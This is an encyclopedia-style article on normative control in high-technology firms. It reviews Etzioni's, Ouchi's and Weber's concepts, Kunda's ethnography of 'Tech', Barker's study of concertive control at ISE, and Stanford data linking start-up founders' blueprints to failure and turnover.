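# Normative control and strong mission cultures in high-technology firms

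## What normative control is

Normative control directs employees' work by shaping their beliefs, feelings and identity, rather than through rules or pay alone. Managers exercise it when they hire people who care about the company's purpose, tell new staff how the founders started out, praise a colleague who stayed late to fix something nobody had asked about, or explain an unpopular decision by appealing to that purpose. Sociologists first applied the idea to churches, political parties and universities. From the 1980s they also applied it to high-technology firms, some of which had a mission culture. In a mission culture, people accept a purpose larger than profit as the reason for decisions, effort and sacrifice. Recent cases include OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models and say they exist to make advanced AI turn out well.

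The concept of normative control leaves open whether the beliefs are true and whether staff are worse off for holding them, although the word "control" sounds critical and many writers on the subject mean it that way. A hospital that selects nurses for their concern for patients, and honours that concern, also relies partly on normative control.

### Etzioni's three kinds of power

The vocabulary comes from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. In *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), he compared organisations as different as prisons, banks and churches by how each gets its lower ranks to comply. The opening chapter, *Compliance as a Comparative Base*, defines compliance as both a person's acting on a directive backed by someone else's power and that person's attitude towards the power, whether committed or alienated. Etzioni called this attitude "involvement".

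| Kind of power | Means | Involvement it tends to produce | Where it predominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Force, confinement, the threat of either | Alienative: intense and negative | Prisons, custodial mental hospitals |
| Utilitarian | Pay, goods, services | Calculative: mild, positive or negative | Factories, banks, insurance companies |
| Normative | Esteem, prestige, acceptance | Moral: intense and positive | Churches, political organisations, universities |

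The category of control depends on its effect on the person subject to it. In his part of the encyclopedia article *Social Control*, Etzioni counted money as utilitarian, although it is strictly a symbol, because it affects people as goods do. A material object that stands for prestige counts as normative. By that test, a grant of shares that an engineer treasures as a sign of trust is both utilitarian and normative. Etzioni also noted that superiors often work through a person's peers, as a teacher may use a class to keep one pupil in line. He called this normative-social power.

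Etzioni thought each kind of power goes with one kind of involvement because a person's involvement depends partly on how legitimate the power seems and partly on how well the directive fits what the person already wanted to do. Prisons use force on people who would otherwise leave, and those people resent it. A wage gives people a self-interested reason to comply, which lasts as long as the terms are good and requires no strong feeling. Esteem motivates only people who already care what the giver thinks, and each time they earn it, they have more to lose by ceasing to care. Etzioni said these pairings hold in most cultures, other things being equal.

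According to Lunenburg's (2012) short summary of Etzioni's theory, *Compliance Theory and Organizational Effectiveness*, two kinds of power tend to neutralise each other when an organisation uses both on the same people. This is easy to accept for coercion, since people who fear an organisation rarely come to identify with it, but it is much less clear for pay. Etzioni put most business firms in the utilitarian category, but he added that organisations use the less alienating means on their higher ranks, and a well-paid engineer with interesting work ranks somewhere between shop-floor workers and top executives.

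Gideon Kunda, who did fieldwork in an American computer company in the 1980s, applied Etzioni's term to engineers of this sort. *Cultural Control and the "Culture Manager"* (Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2000) quotes his definition of normative control as the attempt to direct people's efforts by "controlling the underlying experiences, thoughts and feelings that guide their actions". Under it, people act in the company's interest because they feel committed, identify with its goals and enjoy the work for its own sake. Kunda described this as an exchange in which the company gives symbolic rewards in return for moral attachment. A firm can practise normative control and fail at it, because the definition requires only an attempt.

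Grugulis and colleagues studied a British software consultancy of about 150 people, which they called ConsultancyCo. Its staff had considerable freedom in how they worked, but the firm regulated their social life through weekends away, fancy-dress parties and nights in the pub, all voluntary only in name. The researchers point out that normative control can pass for freedom because it doesn't dictate how people do their tasks. They also found that recruitment, pay and job design mattered at least as much as the social events, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money and belief cancel each other out.

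### Where prices and rules stop working

The management scholar William Ouchi gave the best-known explanation of why some companies cannot simply pay for results. *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) starts from the fact that people who work together have only partly overlapping goals, and that each wants to be sure of a fair return. Providing that assurance takes contracts, audits and supervisors, and Ouchi called the expense "transactions costs". The cheapest way to limit these costs depends on performance ambiguity, which is how hard it is to tell what a given person contributed, and goal incongruence, which is how far that person's aims diverge from the organisation's.

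A market works where contributions are easy to measure, even among people with different goals, because prices carry the information they need. Ouchi's example of a market that fails is a steel mill. Its 10,000 workers could in principle sell their services to one another under contract, but nobody can tell how much each of them added to the steel, so the mill employs and supervises them in a bureaucracy, which runs on rules. Rules are cruder than prices. An organisation needs many of them, no set covers every case, and the exceptions are passed up the hierarchy until the people at the top have too many to handle. Supervisors also need a standard to judge work against. When a task is unique, or inseparable from everyone else's, any standard is arbitrary and the staff will think it unfair.

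The remaining option is to align members' goals with the organisation's. If members share its goals, nobody has to measure their work closely. Ouchi called such an organisation a clan. His main example was the Japanese firm that hired inexperienced workers, taught them to treat the company's goals as their own, and paid them by length of service and number of dependents. In a clan, traditions replace prices and rules. They are unwritten and rather vague, but together they can amount to a theory of how the organisation should run, and a member who grasps it can work out what to do in cases nobody foresaw. Ouchi admired the elegance of this, and he also observed that a clan may direct its members more tightly than explicit rules would.

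Firms that came close to the clan form were typically in technologically advanced or closely integrated industries, where teams do the work and the technology keeps changing. Such firms are vulnerable because close colleagues judge one another by signals too subtle to record, so there is no audit to catch anyone who exploits the trust. New members also need years to absorb the traditions, so rapid turnover prevents them from being passed on. Ouchi did not expect to find pure clans. He quoted Chester Barnard, an earlier management theorist, who doubted that any organisation could survive on material inducements alone or on changed states of mind alone.

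Suppose a research engineer is trying a new method of making software reliable, and nobody will know for a year whether it works. A coercive employer could lock her in the laboratory, but that would not improve her choice of experiments, and she would have a strong reason to hide the ones that failed. An employer who pays by results would have to wait a year for a result, which would also depend on luck and the work of five colleagues. If her bonus depends instead on something countable, such as experiments run or papers written, she will produce more of those. The employer could also require a weekly report and a review before each experiment. But whoever writes these rules knows less about the problem than she does, and she can follow them all while avoiding the test most likely to end the project.

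A normative employer looks for an engineer who badly wants the problem solved and puts her among colleagues whose respect she values. She runs the awkward test in the second month, unprompted, because she wants to know the answer. This costs the employer little and works even when nobody is watching. But if she begins to doubt the purpose, not just the method, she risks her friendships at work and her self-image by saying so. Under the other arrangements, she would have risked a bonus at most. Her manager, who no longer measures her work closely, has few other ways of finding out that something is wrong.

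### Five waves of management talk

Ouchi's argument suggests that managers should rely on shared values whenever the work is hard to measure, but the historical record is less tidy. In *Design and Devotion*, Barley and Kunda (1992) found that, from the 1870s onwards, American management thinking alternated between normative talk, about community and commitment, and rational talk, about methods and systems. They disputed the usual story that it had progressed from coercion to rational calculation and then to the winning of hearts and minds.

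| Wave | Period of surge | Kind | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial betterment | 1870–1900 | Normative | Employers have a duty to improve their workers, with housing, libraries and clubs |
| Scientific management | 1900–1923 | Rational | Experts can find the efficient method, and good pay will win workers over to it |
| Welfare capitalism and human relations | 1923–1955 | Normative | Workers need to belong, so managers must learn to lead groups |
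| Systems rationalism | 1955–1980 | Rational | A firm is a system that trained analysts can plan and control |
| Organisational culture and quality | From 1980 | Normative | A strong shared culture brings commitment, and commitment brings profit |

The early normative wave already had critics. George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built an entire town for his employees. The economist Richard Ely likened it to a gilded cage in 1885, and a violent strike broke out at the company in 1894. A century later, advocates promoted normative control more frankly. Barley and Kunda cite an estimate from a 1982 book on corporate cultures that a strong culture adds an hour or two of productive work per employee per day. Another bestseller of that year praised the manufacturer 3M and, in the same passage, repeated an analyst's comparison of its employees' core beliefs with those of a brainwashed political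 sect.

Barley and Kunda's explanation has a cultural part and an economic part. Western industrial societies have two ideas of what holds people together: common values in a community, and cooperation among individuals because it benefits them. No theory of management can fully reconcile the two, so when one generation of theorists stresses one idea, a later generation can take up the other. Culture thus limits the choice to these two ideas, and economic conditions determine when each one dominates. Some economists see long waves in Western economies, each lasting about fifty years. Talk of rational management surged in the upswings, when new technology made investment in machinery profitable. In the downswings, as returns on capital fell, managers turned to their people. Barley and Kunda also considered a more obvious explanation, that employers take an interest in workers' feelings when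 workers strike, but it did not fit the history. Scientific management spread while Americans were founding unions at a record rate, and the culture wave arrived when union militancy was in decline.

Five waves are a small basis for establishing a cycle, and the dates on both sides of the comparison are estimates. Abrahamson (1997), in *The Emergence and Prevalence of Employee Management Rhetorics*, tested the long-wave thesis on yearly counts of articles from 1875 to 1992 and found that it complemented a rival explanation based on gaps in organisations' performance. *Crossroads—Mediating the Fact-Value Antinomy*, a later history of managerial and legal rhetoric, shares Barley and Kunda's method but departs sharply from their account. Barley and Kunda were tracing what managers and theorists said. They did not claim that managers practised it, and they thought that rational ideas had probably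 dominated practice all along. A company's talk of mission is therefore weak evidence of how it runs, which has to be observed directly.

### Charisma and its routinisation

In young firms, belief in the purpose is often tied to belief in a founder. The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: tradition, legal rules, and charisma. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief that a person has exceptional gifts, whether or not the gifts are real. Because it depends on this belief, it is unstable. It weakens when the leader stops succeeding, and it has no obvious heir.

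Weber used the term "routinisation" for the process that turns charismatic authority into a more durable form, with offices, salaries, written doctrine and a procedure for succession. Followers have reason to want this, because they would like the community to last and their positions to be secure. Growth also makes it necessary, since a founder can know a dozen people personally but not several hundred.

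In 1993 ConsultancyCo was a group of twelve friends who went out together. By 1998 it had about 150 staff, and its sociable managing director, though still on first-name terms with everyone, could no longer hold the firm together by personal contact. In 1997 it had appointed a "culture manager", with a budget that reached £250,000. Grugulis and colleagues read the organised fun as an effort to prevent the routinisation of charisma. It could equally be called routinisation, since the firm had made friendliness part of someone's job and given it a budget.

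### Why staff agree

A visitor to a firm with a strong mission culture will probably find that nearly everyone there seems to believe in the mission. There are at least four possible explanations. The staff may have examined the arguments and found them good. The firm may have hired people who already believed and lost those who stopped. Working there may have persuaded them, through training, ritual and daily contact with other believers. Or some may disagree and keep quiet. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article, points out that outside rewards and penalties can make people conform without changing what they privately think. People also censor themselves, withholding doubts that nobody told them to withhold.

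Standard surveys cannot show why employees say they are committed. At ConsultancyCo, 89% of respondents called themselves fully committed to the company, and 95% said the same of their colleagues. The work was interesting and well paid, the firm recruited with its culture in mind, it spent heavily on persuasion, and its staff may have thought it wise to sound keen. Any one of these would produce such figures.

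Researchers could in principle collect better evidence. To detect selection, they would question people before their first day and trace the candidates who turned the job down. If newcomers already agree as firmly as veterans, the workplace has not changed many minds. Persuasion should appear as a change in the same people over time. Comparing new staff with old is not enough, because doubters leave, which makes the veterans look more convinced even if nobody has changed their mind. To detect silence, researchers would compare what people say in a meeting with what they say anonymously, to an outsider, or after they have left and have no shares or references at stake. They would also find out what happened to the last person who objected.

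Good reasons are the hardest to establish, since people can offer reasons for whatever they believe. The best sign is that staff change their minds when the facts change, even when the new conclusion is awkward for the firm. Two weaker signs are that they can state the strongest objection fairly and that well-informed people with no stake in the company reach the same view. Comparison with outsiders is especially useful where agreement grows with time on the job, because long-serving staff may have absorbed the company line or may have learned things that outsiders do not know. But where a company keeps its work secret, few outsiders are equally well informed.

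These histories do not settle whether the belief is true, but they affect how strongly employees' agreement counts as evidence for it. If a firm hires only people who hold a certain view, agreement among a thousand employees mainly shows that the firm selected for that view. The histories also mix, often within one person, who may have arrived half convinced, grown surer among friends, and kept one doubt private. Ethnographers who spend months inside a firm are well placed to hear that doubt in casual conversation, but they have difficulty judging selection because the hiring is done before they arrive.

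## A computer company in the 1980s: Kunda's study of "Tech"

The best-known study of normative control among engineers is Gideon Kunda's ethnography of a large American high-technology company that he called "Tech". It began as his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Engineering culture* (1987), and became a book, *Engineering Culture* (1992). The revised edition (2006) added an epilogue. Tech's managers described the company as informal, flexible and non-authoritarian, and said it rewarded initiative and helped people grow. Kunda argued that their constant efforts to promote this picture were a form of control, aimed at what engineers thought and felt.

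### The company and the fieldwork

Kunda did not name the firm, but readers widely identify it as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a minicomputer maker. DEC was the second-largest computer manufacturer in 1987, the year of the thesis, according to Goodwin and Johnson (2024) in *DEC*. Circumstantial evidence supports the identification. An attendee's notes on a talk by Kunda, *Gideon Kunda on the social organization of temporary work in Silicon Valley* (2005), place the company he studied on Route 128, the highway around Boston where many computer firms were based. One of his two thesis supervisors, the social psychologist Edgar Schein, consulted for DEC and its founder, Ken Olsen, from 1966 to 1992, according to Ross (2018) in *Leadership was crucial in the rise and fall of DEC*. If Tech is DEC, Schein was advising the company while his student studied it, which may have helped Kunda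 gain access.

By then, business writers were already holding the company up as a model. In a 1995 essay, also titled *Engineering Culture*, Kunda described two academic camps. One repeated the official story, that the culture drove employees to both high performance and personal fulfilment, and gave it jargon and legitimacy. The other treated that story as a disguise for a tyrannical attempt to get inside people's minds. Kunda's own book is critical, but he wanted to take culture seriously as a research subject by finding out what employees did with the official story.

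Kunda did his research in the engineering division, drawing on company documents, in-depth interviews, and observation of everyday encounters and rituals. Each source has a weakness. Documents record what managers wanted staff to believe, and some staff may never have read them. At a meeting, an observer sees how people behave when colleagues are watching. In a private interview, people can drop that performance but may put on another. An engineer has reason to sound devoted in front of a vice-president, but may not want to seem naive to a researcher from MIT. By comparing the two settings, a researcher can tell that people adjust to their audience, but not which version is sincere.

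Most studies of control at work had looked at people low in the hierarchy. In a review quoted by the publisher of the 2006 edition, the organisation scholar Barbara Czarniawska praised Kunda for studying executives and senior professionals as both the subjects and the objects of control. A middle manager at such a firm, for example, explains the culture to new engineers and then listens to a more senior manager's speech about it. Kunda could compare these full members with people who worked beside them without full membership, such as temporary workers.

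Nobody asked the engineers what they believed before they joined, so Tech may have attracted people who already shared its values. Tech was famous for its culture, as Peter Scott pointed out in a 1992 *Book Review* in *Sociology*, so applicants knew roughly what to expect, and those who disliked it could go elsewhere. Kunda was also a lone observer, and the company's pseudonym makes his account hard for others to check. He discussed his own part in the research in an appendix subtitled "A Confessional of Sorts".

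### How the culture reached the engineers

Tech had grown from a couple of hundred employees to tens of thousands at many sites, according to *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book. The labour economist Richard Edwards, whom Grugulis and colleagues cite, thought that staff do not transfer their loyalty from an employer they deal with every day to an abstract "organisation", and he expected growing firms to rely on machinery and rules instead. Tech's managers tried to keep staff loyal without relying on personal contact with the founder.

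Managers and in-house culture specialists first wrote the culture down, turning habits and stories from the early years into an explicit account of what Tech was and what sort of person did well there. Talking About Organizations sums up the formula as hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company. Internal publications spread the account to people who had never met the founder.

Written values tend to be broad. The software consultancy that Grugulis and colleagues studied had a nine-line culture statement that included "Make decisions" and "Learn from mistakes without fear". No supervisor could check whether an employee had obeyed the instruction to make decisions. The employee has to work out what it requires, and a conscientious person may ask more of herself than a manager would dare to. Employees can also use a broad value to challenge their managers. Many former DEC staff described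 "Doing the right thing" as a key value in how they approached their jobs, according to O'Reilly's *The Lasting Legacy of Digital Equipment Corporation*, a chapter from Schein's later book on the company. An engineer who thinks a product is bad can appeal to that phrase against her manager, though the manager can do the same and usually has the final decision.

People at Tech also repeated the ideology aloud on occasions that Kunda called "presentational rituals", such as speeches by senior managers, training sessions and ordinary work meetings. The speeches were the most carefully staged; Talking About Organizations describes the leaders' messages as choreographed. Employees could sit through a speech without paying attention, but in training they had to discuss the culture, apply it to cases and use its vocabulary in front of others.

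The British consultancy took this further. Twice a year it took all its Manchester staff to a hotel, except for two telephone operators left in charge of the office. The founder explained his plans for the company, and then the culture manager ran exercises in which staff might dress up as sheep or use their teamwork to "save the world". She told Grugulis and colleagues that the firm spent money on culture because "we want our people to have a sense of belonging which makes them loyal". The engineers Kunda studied worked for a far larger company on another continent, but its culture specialists had much the same job.

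In work meetings the engineers took over from the specialists. They presented themselves to one another as the kind of people the culture described and corrected colleagues who strayed, an example of Etzioni's normative-social power. Suppose an engineer says in a project review that the schedule is impossible and that he doesn't intend to work weekends to meet it. His manager doesn't need to reply. A colleague may ask what he would propose instead, or remark that people here usually find a way. Either response is reasonable and may be sincere, but it moves the discussion from the schedule to the engineer's attitude, and everyone else at the table sees what happens to someone who objects that way.

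The engineers at Tech still had interesting work and real discretion over it, which explains some of their enthusiasm. Grugulis and colleagues place Tech among firms where the reality seemed to match the rhetoric, in that managers gave staff responsibility as well as demanding it. They contrast such firms with the more common case, in which senior managers try to reshape the culture of a shop floor and rarely succeed. If Tech is DEC, the engineers also worked for one of the most admired companies in America at the height of its success, and people tend to think well of a successful employer. A single study made in good years cannot show how much of their attachment came from the company's rituals and how much from its success.

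### Embracing the role and stepping back from it

Kunda described the engineers' responses using terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A person who embraces a role becomes absorbed in it and is, for the moment, the person it calls for. Role distancing means using irony, cynicism or detachment to show that one is not fully that person. Goffman's example was a merry-go-round. A small child rides the wooden horse with complete seriousness, while an older one keeps riding but clowns about to show everyone that he is more than a child on a wooden horse.

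At Tech, the same engineer could speak for the company's values with conviction in a meeting, make fun of them afterwards, and then stay late to finish the work. Both the speech and the joke could be sincere, just as many people are devoted to a family or a religion that they also laugh about. The difficulty for the engineers was that the company had an interest in both attitudes. It wanted wholehearted commitment, but it also prided itself on employing people who thought for themselves, so an engineer who never stepped back from its values would have looked rather foolish.

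Tech permitted employees to joke about its culture. A review in the *Sloan Management Review*, quoted by the bookseller of the 1992 edition, called irony the pervasive response among employees, defined it as both acceptance and detachment, and concluded that the culture undermined itself. The sociologist W. Richard Scott drew nearly the opposite lesson in a comment printed with the 2006 edition, writing that cultural pressures affect employees who often know they are being manipulated and who distance themselves from the official beliefs.

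Scott's reading fits the behaviour better. If irony had freed the engineers from the culture, they would probably have worked less or refused more, and the harm that Kunda recorded suggests that many did neither. Goffman himself noticed that distance from a role can help someone perform it. He described surgeons who joked during operations to keep their assistants calm, which made the operations go better. An engineer who can laugh at a slogan has less need to dispute it, and can keep working for the company without feeling fooled. But the *Review*'s conclusion may hold over a longer period. Employees who see official statements as a performance may stop believing any of them, including the true ones, and managers will then struggle to persuade anybody in a crisis.

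Joking about the company can make serious objections harder to raise. Suppose an engineer thinks a project will fail and jokes about it over lunch, borrowing one of the company's slogans. Everybody laughs, including her manager, who has now heard the doubt in a form that needs no answer. If she later raises it seriously in a formal review, she breaks the convention that sensible people treat such things lightly, and her colleagues may wonder why she is suddenly so upset. Her manager can also cite such jokes as proof that people at the company say whatever they like.

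The joke may also have helped her, because the laughter showed her who shares her doubt, and three engineers who share it can go to the manager together. An attentive manager can also learn from jokes what official reports leave out, and act on it. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would have to follow particular doubts from the lunch table onwards and record which ones changed a decision. Kunda's evidence shows that irony was common and that the company could tolerate it, but not how many objections it replaced.

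Czarniawska read Kunda's book as describing a spiral of contribution and opposition, in which the cleverest manipulators can turn out to be dupes while their apparent victims keep their dignity. A manager who speaks for the culture every week may be more attached to it than anyone in the audience, since he has the least opportunity to laugh at it. Her reading therefore helps correct the view that managers know the truth and engineers have been deceived.

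### Burnout and the people outside

Among the harms Kunda described was burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that can follow long overwork. Autonomy contributed to it. An engineer who chooses her own hours, on a project she cares about, has no schedule set by a supervisor to show her when she has done enough. If she collapses, she and everyone around her can blame her for managing herself badly, rather than a supervisor for demanding too much. Talking About Organizations puts it harshly, claiming that Tech extracted the most from its people "while breaking their lives in the process".

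An ethnography can't support that claim about the workforce as a whole. Fieldwork can show how people burn out at a company, but showing that they do so unusually often requires a count and a comparison with engineers elsewhere. Competition is another possible explanation, since project work at Tech was highly competitive and cut-throat, according to the same summary. Engineers whose project might lose out to another have a reason to work late whether or not they believe in the company. Competition and belief in the company probably reinforced each other, because people who have given up their evenings for a project will want to think it was worth it.

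The MIT economist Michael Piore, in his comment on the 2006 edition, accepted that the autonomy was real and said the book even celebrated it. He then listed those who suffered for it: people the company shut out of it, people who became overcommitted, and people who overstepped its boundaries, often without meaning to. The last group is the most revealing because, when the limits of acceptable behaviour are a matter of shared feeling rather than written rules, employees may discover a limit only by crossing it, and they have no text to consult beforehand or appeal to afterwards.

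Temporary workers were among those shut out. They worked alongside the engineers, but the company had not promised them growth or belonging and did not seek the same devotion from them. Nobody was trying to shape their inner lives, but they had less security and were not included in the company's talk of community. A strong sense of "us" requires some boundary, and at Tech that boundary separated people who did related work in the same office.

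### Decline, and Kunda's second thoughts

DEC's revenue reached $14 billion by 1991, according to Ross. The company cut tens of thousands of jobs during the 1990s and ceased to exist in 1998, when the personal-computer maker Compaq bought it. Mass layoffs show how uneven the exchange of symbolic rewards for moral attachment can be, because the company can end it abruptly while the employee's attachment may last for years. Grugulis and colleagues give another example, the British bank TSB, which announced some 5,000 redundancies shortly after it launched a programme to change its culture.

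Former insiders disagree about whether the culture was to blame for DEC's fall. Schein, in *DEC Is Dead, Long Live DEC*, argued that the culture Olsen created gave the company important advantages in its early years but later hindered it. Gordon Bell, a former head of engineering at DEC, rejected this in his appendix to the book, *Last word & appendix for Ed Schein's Digital/DEC book* (2006). He blamed ignorance and incompetence among the top three to five leaders, and a weak board that removed Olsen and then chose the wrong successor. He pointed out that Hewlett-Packard and IBM had not died, and he described DEC's culture as open, honest and committed to basing decisions on data.

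Schein had spent decades advising companies on culture, and Bell had helped to build this one, so both had something to defend. Ross complained that Schein focused almost exclusively on culture, and Goodwin and Johnson also thought that much else mattered, including the technology. The disagreement between Schein and Bell matters for normative control because their explanations are compatible on one point. An open culture lets engineers tell their leaders that the market is changing, but it does not make the leaders act, and engineers who trust the company to do the right thing may take longer to notice that it hasn't.

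Many former employees still told Schein, a long-serving consultant to DEC, that working there had been the high spot of their careers. They no longer had a manager to please, so this is better evidence of sincere attachment than anything they might have said in a meeting. But people who hated DEC or burned out there are less likely to stay in touch with him.

In the epilogue to the revised edition, Kunda reviewed the company's later fortunes, reassessed his argument and asked how relevant corporate culture still was. *Gideon Kunda on the social organization of temporary work in Silicon Valley* records that he had grown uncomfortable with the praise of corporate culture in the early 1990s, and just as uncomfortable with the praise of temporary work later in the decade. By the time of the epilogue, he and Stephen Barley, his co-author on the history of management talk, had also studied engineers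 whom staffing agencies placed with Silicon Valley firms. The agencies typically kept 40% of what the client paid.

These contractors had almost none of what Tech had offered its employees. They received no employee benefits and could not go to the company picnic, and a manager could have one replaced by calling the agency. Some engineers loved contract work. They saw themselves as experts first and built a professional identity around being outsiders, so they had less need for irony about a company that had never treated them as members. They also had to keep looking for the next job while doing the current one.

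Managers who used contractors still faced the problem that normative control is meant to solve. Engineers depend on one another, and a project succeeds only if they put in more than a contract can specify. Managers who had hired contractors as interchangeable parts therefore had to treat them as people again. The longer a contractor stayed, the more she knew about how the work was done and the more it cost to replace her. Kunda summed up the resulting message to contractors as "we disregard you—we love you".

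## What growth does to shared values: a circuit-board maker and Silicon Valley start-ups

Tech needed specialists to write its culture down because its tens of thousands of employees could no longer learn it from the founder. A much smaller firm has the same problem once it hires people who were not there when everyone agreed on what mattered. Someone has to explain the agreement to them, and explanations repeated to each newcomer tend to become rules. At ISE Communications, an American circuit-board maker with 150 workers, the workers wrote those rules themselves and enforced them on one another.

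### From values to rules at ISE

James Barker did fieldwork at ISE from 1990 to 1992 and published the case as *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993). The firm had been a division of a large communications corporation until its managers bought it in the 1980s. Competition threatened its survival, and in 1988 the vice-president for manufacturing replaced supervisors with self-managing teams. According to *The Significance of Suffering in Organizations* (Gill, 2019), which compares ISE with three other workplaces, each team could make its own decisions as long as it respected the company's stated values, above all responsibility for the company's performance.

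The teams began by talking about how they wanted to work. A core group agreed on which values mattered to them, what would allow them to do the job and what gave them pride. They concluded that customers should get their orders on time and that everyone should do a fair share. These principles were broad and hard to dispute, but people who had been in the discussions needed nothing more exact, because when an order was running late, they knew what they had promised.

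Business then improved and the teams took on new workers, many of them temporary at first. The newcomers had missed the discussions in which the original members worked out their values, so the original members taught them those values as norms for a good team member, such as coming in on time and staying late when an order required it. Later the teams made the norms explicit and attached penalties. One team decided that anyone who came in late for a third time and would do nothing about it had to leave. By the end of Barker's fieldwork, ISE had rules about as rigid as those of the old hierarchy.

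Barker called the result concertive control, a term he took from the communication scholars Phillip Tompkins and George Cheney. Team members control one another in the name of values they agreed on. Concertive control resembles what Etzioni called normative-social power, except that no superior had to prompt the workers' peers. The workers still reached their consensus within limits set by the vice-president, who had decided that there would be teams and which company values they had to respect.

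Barker concluded that the teams had tightened the "iron cage", Weber's image for modern rational organisation. Under the old system a worker could relax when the supervisor walked away, but now every colleague on the line watched her all day. She had also been able to think of rules she disliked as the supervisor's, and complain about them to her friends. Once she had helped write the rules and her friends were enforcing them, objecting meant going back on her word in front of them.

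Several workers told Barker that teamwork was stressful and made demands on their identity, but Gill reports from Barker's later book that they did not want to give it up. When asked why she kept coming back, one said that you feel successful when your team is successful. Most never seriously considered resisting. Joey, a temporary worker, worked hard but liked to wander across the shop and chat. His teammates dismissed him, though a supervisor might well have put up with him.

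Barker was judging the quality of the control, and he had no measure of it before and after the change. He arrived two years after the supervisors had gone, so what he knew of life under them came largely from workers' memories. Workers may also have put in the effort out of fear, since the firm had been in danger and many newcomers had no permanent job. Tighter control isn't necessarily worse for the people under it, either. Conscientious workers may prefer a strict rule about lateness to covering for colleagues who are never on time. But none of this affects the sequence Barker described, in which the values hardened because the group grew, whether or not anyone wanted them to.

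### What start-up founders had in mind

ISE is one factory. To find out how commitment fares across many firms, the sociologists James Baron and Michael Hannan set up the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies in 1994. They chose Silicon Valley technology companies with at least ten employees, in fields such as computing, semiconductors and medical devices. With a few exceptions, the firms were no more than ten years old. The chief executives of 186 firms agreed to take part, but missing interviews and other gaps meant that each analysis covered fewer. Baron, Burton and Hannan's *The Road Taken*, an early paper from the project, covers 100 firms, and the main analysis of failure covers 154.

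Baron, Hannan and Burton asked each founder whether he or she had started out with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. In *Labor Pains* (2001), they coded the answers on three dimensions. Attachment is what ties employees to the firm. Some founders counted on interesting work and some simply on pay, while others wanted a family feeling and a personal bond with the company, which the researchers labelled "love". Selection is the basis for hiring, which could be current skills for a particular job, long-term potential, or fit with the firm's values and people. Control is how work is coordinated, whether by colleagues and a shared culture, by professional training, by formal procedures or by the boss in person.

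Three kinds of attachment, three of selection and four of control allow 36 combinations. Just over half of the founders chose one of the following five.

| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Founders (of 156) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 49 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 |
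| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 5 |

The other 70 founders had mixed blueprints. Engineering was the default in Silicon Valley, and the coders also assigned it to answers that pointed in no clear direction. They classified founders under the commitment model only if they said fairly plainly that belonging mattered more than the work or the money. The commitment model closely resembles Ouchi's clan, and people in Silicon Valley associated it with the revered early years of Hewlett-Packard. About 3% of founders wanted love and fit but intended to supervise everyone themselves, which Baron and colleagues called "an autocratic cult variant on the commitment model".

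### How the blueprints fared

The project followed the firms until June 2001. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished without trace or was sold in what observers regarded as a defeat. By that definition, 28 of the 154 firms failed. The next table gives each blueprint's rates of failure and stock-market listing as multiples of the rates for engineering firms, after allowing for industry, revenue, venture capital and market conditions. Turnover is compared with that of firms that began as bureaucracies and remained so. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

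| Founder's blueprint | Failure | Listing | Monthly growth in market value after listing | Staff turnover where the blueprint stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No failures | 3.2 times* | 2% lower | No clear difference |
| Star | 0.3 times | 0.8 times | 6% higher* | Higher* |
| Engineering | 1 | 1 | Baseline | No clear difference |
| Bureaucracy | 0.6 times | 1.5 times | 1% lower | Baseline |
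| Autocracy | 2.3 times | 1.3 times | 5% lower* | Higher* |

Commitment firms thus did best at surviving and going public, but their performance after going public was unremarkable. Their record of no failures could be due to chance, since eleven firms drawn at random from the 154 would include none of the 28 failures about one time in ten. Their lead in stock-market listings is better supported, though it also depends on a handful of companies.

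Rigoglioso (2007), summarising the research for Stanford's business school, reports Hannan's view that bureaucratic and autocratic firms had the highest failure rates. The published estimates don't support this for bureaucratic firms, which had a lower failure rate than engineering-model firms, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Hannan and colleagues suspect that commitment worked partly because it was unfashionable. Commentators in the 1990s were saying it had disappeared from Silicon Valley, where engineers changed jobs constantly. A founder who offered belonging was therefore making a rare and expensive promise, and employees may have responded with extra effort. Because founders can talk about belonging without providing it, Burton and O'Reilly (2004), in *Walking the talk*, examined high-tech start-ups' employment practices separately from the values their leaders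 professed. Both were associated with more stock-market listings and fewer failures, and each tended to strengthen the benefit of the other.

Firms that kept a bureaucratic blueprint were as good at retaining staff as firms that kept a commitment blueprint, even though Silicon Valley engineers were supposed to hate bureaucracy. The founder of one bureaucratic firm wrote the employee handbook as her first task as chief executive, and set up controls suited to a far larger company. She had a reputation for good relations with her staff, and few of them left. Baron and colleagues suggest that founders like her hired people who were ready for rules. Her employees had never been told that the firm was a family, so they did not have to watch it change from one into a formal organisation.

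### The price of changing the blueprint

By the time the researchers visited, 75 of 156 firms had a chief executive whose blueprint differed from the founder's. Those firms later failed at about three times the rate of the others. Hiring a chief executive from outside made no detectable difference to failure if the blueprint stayed the same. Weber's account of routinisation would predict this, since a routinised firm depends more on the founder's ideas than on the founder.

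Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on whether a firm got listed. After listing, though, the market value of firms that had changed it while keeping an inside chief executive grew about 5% a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues compound this over three years and calculate that a firm that stayed the same would be worth 5.8 times as much. That estimate is uncertain, because only 42 firms supplied the data and the monthly difference was smaller, at 3%, for firms that had changed both blueprint and chief executive. Over three years, a 3% difference would produce a less than threefold gap.

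Staff left too, with turnover averaging 13% a year. Baron and colleagues' simplest equation implies that, compared with a firm that had changed none of the three dimensions, a firm that had changed one lost about four more employees in every hundred each year, and a firm that had changed all three lost about fourteen more. (They give the last figure as 3.9 because they squared the difference between two square roots instead of squaring each root and then subtracting.) After four years, 57% of an original group of employees remain if turnover is 13% a year, but fewer than 30% remain if it is 26%.

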